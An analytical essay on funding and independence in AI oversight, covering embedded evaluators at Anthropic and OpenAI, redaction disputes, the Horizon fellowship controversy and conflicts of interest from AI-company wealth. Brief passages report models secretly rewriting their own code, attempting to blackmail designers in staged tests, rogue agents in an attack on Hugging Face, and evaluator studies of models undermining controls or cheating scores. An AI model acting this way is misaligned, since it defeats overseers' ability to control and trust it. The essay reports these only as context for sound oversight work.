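In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and office space. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may tell readers whether it thinks the removals were justified.

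Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much such removals can matter. It examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this report, Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, a broader right than the one it had described in October. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is sensible if one fears a race, but the removals leave the public to take much of METR's judgment on trust.

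OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organizations:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It also plans to test the company's monitoring.
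- Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on the scoring, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors can see unreleased models, training data and other internal material, depending on their task. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

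Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access, and several researchers think the access they have falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the program and identifies Apollo's subject as a central worry, but he agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's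 promise.

The two AI companies have granted the kinds of access that catastrophic-risk evaluators most wanted. METR, Apollo and Transluce will study deception, monitoring and the speed of AI research, but none has announced a study of discrimination in lending or medical care. Someone studying such discrimination would often need access to a bank or a hospital, which neither AI company can grant.

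The evaluators still depend on the companies' permission, whatever they test for. Both companies acted on voluntary pledges and can let the arrangements lapse. MacArthur's policy grants could help the catastrophic-risk side too, since a law giving auditors the right to enter, interview staff and publish would still apply to a developer that had changed its mind. However, a law that covered only hospitals and lenders would not help an evaluator who wanted to study an unreleased model.

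### Looking for shared grantees

None of MacArthur's eight recipients appears in a sample of 25 grants from Open Philanthropy's records, made around 2025 and nearly all for AI risk. The sample is too small to rule out shared grantees elsewhere in the two funders' portfolios. Open Philanthropy's list includes the Centre for the Governance of AI, Epoch AI and several training programs for safety researchers, while MacArthur's is mostly think tanks and groups that study technology's effects on society.

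MacArthur's money and AI safety funding may meet at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Open Philanthropy gave it $240,597 for work on export controls for AI chips. The institute also studies the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, but a MacArthur grant for that work remains unconfirmed. The institute credits the McGovern Foundation as a funder in *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST's AI Risk Reduction* (2025) and on the page for its *AI Risk Reduction Initiative*. The McGovern Foundation is MacArthur's partner in Current AI, so the institute at least connects Open Philanthropy with one of MacArthur's allies.

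Grant records also leave out the proposals a funder turned down and its reasons. Technology in the Public Interest does not currently accept unsolicited proposals, so a safety laboratory missing from its grants may never have had the chance to apply. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. If a researcher on biased hiring software gets nothing from Coefficient Giving, the database won't show whether its staff judged the work less important than preventing a catastrophe or had no time to look into it.

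## How reporters, scholars and other funders see the divide

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, made a case against the catastrophic-risk donors, and critics were still repeating it three years later. The article does not mention Sears or MacArthur.

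### The Washington fellows

The salaries came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, setting aside nearly $3 million that year for the first fellows. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

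Open Philanthropy spent far more on think tanks. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants, and the RAND Corporation $15.5 million in the spring of 2023. Politico also traced personal ties between Open Philanthropy and AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy program officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president.

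Critics feared that talk of extinction would use up Congress's attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought it would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and weakened privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest. Raji also expected a licensing regime to benefit the leading companies, because few others could meet its requirements. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to the fellowship arrangement because he thought congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest.

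Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the organization had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows, that many of its AI policy grantees did not share its fears, and that nobody was motivated by money. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the program did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also promising ideological diversity. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

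On licensing, Levine and Raji were partly talking about different companies. Suppose a license costs $10 million a year. A company with a budget of $10 billion would hardly notice, while a start-up with $50 million would lose a fifth of its money. Levine answered that the start-up wouldn't need a license, since the rules would cover only the most advanced models. But it would need one if it tried to build such a model and compete with OpenAI, and Raji's objection would then apply. The leading companies also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

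The charge about attention is harder to test. Later that month President Biden signed the executive order that Sears praised for its treatment of civil and human rights, so fear of catastrophe had not stopped the White House from addressing those subjects. But Venkatasubramanian was worried about Congress, which did not have to vote on the order.

Lazzaro (2023) went further than Politico in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, telling Fortune's readers that Silicon Valley was trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside". She mentioned the fellowships alongside the nearly $69 million that five technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2022. Her account treats Open Philanthropy as an arm of the industry, which Politico's evidence of personal and financial ties suggests but does not prove.

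In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the claim that companies invented the danger for profit. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. These points are a good reply to anyone who thinks the fear is fake, but they do much less to answer Raji, because a sincere donor can still crowd out other subjects and help the largest companies by accident.

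### How journalists sort the funders

Politico sorted people by whether they worried about present or long-term harms, a division similar to Campos and Schiff's between the ethics and extreme-risk communities. In July 2023, the Chronicle of Philanthropy had instead sorted them by whether they were hopeful or worried about AI and whether their money came from technology. Its reporter, Kay Dervishi, found that technology billionaires mostly funded promising uses of AI, while foundations without technology fortunes gave more attention to its dangers.

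MacArthur fits that pattern. Open Philanthropy, with its Facebook money, is an exception, and Dervishi discussed it alongside Elon Musk, who gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. She counts both MacArthur and Open Philanthropy as skeptics but separates them by the origin of their wealth, not by whether they fear biased software or extinction.

By October 2025 the contrast was between foundations and developers. The Associated Press story *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million* presented Humanity AI as an attempt to reduce wealthy companies' control over AI. Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation said the future should not belong to "a few leaders in Silicon Valley". John Palfrey wanted decisions about AI to start from how to give people and their families a brighter future, rather than how to make language models "the biggest and fastest".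 The story doesn't mention Open Philanthropy, which would be awkward to place because it funded guardrails on AI companies while its main donors had invested in one.

The Omidyar Network, which leads Humanity AI with MacArthur, would also be hard to place on either side of the divide. It took an ownership stake in Anthropic in 2024, saying it aimed to maintain the company's ethical commitments, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Both Omidyar and Open Philanthropy have supported EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI systems make decisions. The catastrophic-risk donors therefore share at least one grantee with MacArthur's closest allies, even if none appears on MacArthur's own list.

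Some of the funders also pay for journalism. The Chronicle disclosed in 2023 that MacArthur was one of its financial supporters, and MacArthur also supports the Pulitzer Center's network of reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is close to the AI safety movement, has pledged $10 million for AI coverage by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). None of this shows that a donor shaped a particular article.

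### Why the catastrophic-risk donors want company

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor that when his organization took up AI safety about ten years ago, it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he argued that philanthropy should pay for guardrails because government moves slowly and because, he said of the companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Sears's case for MacArthur's involvement is much the same, but the two funders spend their money on different dangers.

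Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a few weeks before the organization took that name, argued that evidence had begun to support worries about AI that had once been theoretical. It cited AI systems that outperformed human experts on virology tasks relevant to making new pathogens. Some models had secretly rewritten their own code or tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. Experts and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain tests. Models reached some of those abilities within months.

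The importance of a fivefold rise depends on the starting point. If the risk started at 1 in 1,000 a year, for example, it would rise to 1 in 200. That is high for an event that might kill millions of people, so a donor can accept this argument without holding any view about the far future. The evidence for a permanent loss of human control was weaker, because models that misbehave in a staged test are still some way from escaping anyone's control. The attack on Hugging Face the following summer strengthened that part of the case.

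Coefficient Giving bases its claim that AI safety is underfunded on a comparison with climate change, though the ratio of funding between the two doesn't show how much either should get. Philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate risk in 2023, which Coefficient Giving's staff estimated at about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, so if climate giving has stayed the same, the ratio has fallen to at most 15 to 1.

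The essay gives several reasons why Coefficient Giving does not want to be nearly alone in the field:

- Good Ventures, its main funder, declines some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff think are excellent. Some conservative policy groups may be a poor fit, for example.
- Policy groups gain credibility from suitable donors. A right-of-center group benefits from right-of-center money and a European group from European money.
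- Many grantees want no more than a minority of their budget to come from one source, so a dollar from someone else can release another from Good Ventures.
- Other donors can correct its mistakes. It admits that it was slow to see how much technical safety research had become worth paying for, and it was glad that a smaller fund had got there first.

Coefficient Giving's staff say they can usually offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures spends on AI safety. The organization is recruiting those donors, and outsiders could not easily check its estimate. Still, the recruiting has had some success. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's center on philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than herself and Moskovitz in 2025, about a fifth of its total that year.

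Sears and Palfrey also ask for wider participation, and Palfrey's remark that no single organization has all the answers is close to Coefficient Giving's worry about its own blind spots. But Coefficient Giving mainly wants more people to pay for work on a problem it has already chosen, while MacArthur wants more people to have a say in what the problem is. If a billionaire gave $100 million to study racial bias in lending software, the shortage that concerns Coefficient Giving would remain. If the money went instead to laboratories working on loss of control, MacArthur could still complain that the people most exposed to AI had no part in the decision.

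In Asterisk's July 2026 debate, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger argued for letting donors choose because philanthropy can serve people whom both politics and markets neglect. He pointed out that the people who would benefit from a malaria vaccine do not vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies. This approach relies on the donor to judge correctly what absent people need. Humanity AI's open call instead puts the people most affected in charge of each project, which does not work for people who are not yet born.

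### Foundations answer to no voters either

Berger's opponent in that debate was Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who wrote *Just Giving*, a book on philanthropy and democracy. Reich defines big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He thinks it deserves scrutiny, not gratitude, especially when the state supports it with tax relief and lets it last forever with little accountability. The danger to democracy grows, he argues, the more a philanthropist tries to change public policy. (Asterisk receives money from Coefficient Giving, and disclosed this.)

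Reich did not mention MacArthur, but his criticism covers it because it is a private foundation with no fixed end date and its AI program pays for work on laws and standards. Reich does see a legitimate role for such funders, which is to pay for long experiments that neither markets nor elections would support and then ask a legislature to adopt what works. A MacArthur grant to develop a hospital audit would meet this standard if lawmakers remained free to reject the audit. Much of Coefficient Giving's research would also meet it. Paying the salaries of people who draft bills is harder to defend by that standard.

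Berger finds Reich's standard too strict. He sees a large gift, like a small one, as someone's attempt to act on a personal idea of the good, and he thinks a liberal society should leave room for that. Reich replied that most people with an idea about schools, unlike Bill Gates, can't launch a pilot program to test it. Reich is more persuasive here, at least for grants meant to change laws that bind everyone.

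Conservatives have attacked MacArthur by name. Capital Research Center's *Cash for crazymaking* puts the foundation's net assets at $8 billion and its yearly grants at over $300 million, and accuses it of spending the grant money on left-wing causes. The article is a polemic and isn't about AI, but one episode in it is relevant to the Horizon dispute. MacArthur approved $3.2 million in grants to the San Francisco District Attorney's office between 2020 and 2022, then withheld a further $625,000 in August 2024. It disapproved of how many people the new district attorney was jailing and of the racial disparities among them, and her chief of staff told the foundation to keep its money.

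MacArthur, like Open Philanthropy, has paid for work inside a public office, and in this case it used a grant to pressure an elected prosecutor. A foundation is entitled to stop paying for a program that no longer serves its purpose, and MacArthur might well say so, but it does not appear to have answered the article.

### Money from the companies themselves

Anthropic's success has made the question of influence much more pressing. In *Investing in the public benefit*, dated October 18, 2026, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at $1.5 trillion, which makes the 5 percent worth $75 billion, more than nine times MacArthur's assets. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises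 hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The OpenAI Foundation holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion, according to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026).

How much of this will reach charities, and when, is very uncertain. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that AI fortunes could add $37 billion a year to American giving, assuming that donors spend a tenth of $370 billion annually. Reich noted that wealthy people have usually given 1 or 1.5 percent. At that rate, the same fortunes would add about $4 billion to $5.5 billion a year. Valuations also change quickly. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll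 give away billions. Where will it go?* put Anthropic's value in February 2026 at $380 billion, about a quarter of its value at the listing.

Critics now cite the new wealth when they make the old charge. Crozier (2026) did so in the Washington Examiner in September, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. In a post on X that month, Kevin Bass claimed that Good Ventures held over $7 billion in Anthropic stock and that METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, was therefore "on Anthropic's payroll" (Bass, 2026). Even his own evidence does not support this, because a donor's shares are not a payment from the company. The milder charge that the donors' interests are mixed has some merit. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna has said that they moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but the nonprofit, which the spokesperson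 did not name, would still have more to give away if the shares rose.

The conflict of interest could also bias work against Anthropic's rivals. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. If Redwood's backers gain when Anthropic does well, one could suspect them of wanting a harsh report on OpenAI, its main rival. Nothing suggests that this affected the investigation, but the suspicion is easy to raise and Redwood would struggle to disprove it.

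TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a different worry, that a fall in AI shares would also reduce funding for examining AI companies, perhaps just when their systems need more examination. For now this is mostly a forecast, since Coefficient Giving's money has come largely from a Facebook fortune. A crash might also mean that AI had turned out less powerful than investors hoped, in which case there would be less to fear. But a crash that followed a serious accident would be much worse, because auditors would lose funding just as demand for their work rose.

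People inside effective altruism share some of these concerns. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the movement's forum, predicts that Anthropic's employees will tend to fund similar things because they know the same people, hear the same information and profit from the same company. Its author concedes that drug company employees often give to groups that criticize the industry, and that government funding for AI safety is growing. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

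Money from such donors does not always buy silence. The Center for AI Safety got $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Just before Anthropic's listing, the center signed a public statement that the company warns of AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the attempt reckless. We can't tell from this one case how many other groups keep quiet.

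MacArthur is better placed to stay independent. Its endowment predates the AI companies, and its program does not depend on Anthropic's success. Its allies are less independent, since Omidyar has a stake in Anthropic and Google has put money into Current AI. Any endowment that owns a broad range of American shares probably has some financial interest in AI by now.

Public-interest groups may soon face the problem more directly. Anthropic plans to keep most of its safety research inside the company, and it gives AI's effect on workers as its example for the new fund, a subject Humanity AI's program also covers. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but it may make large donations to nonprofits. A labor research group that accepted such a donation would have to explain, as Redwood does now, why its findings about AI companies deserve trust.
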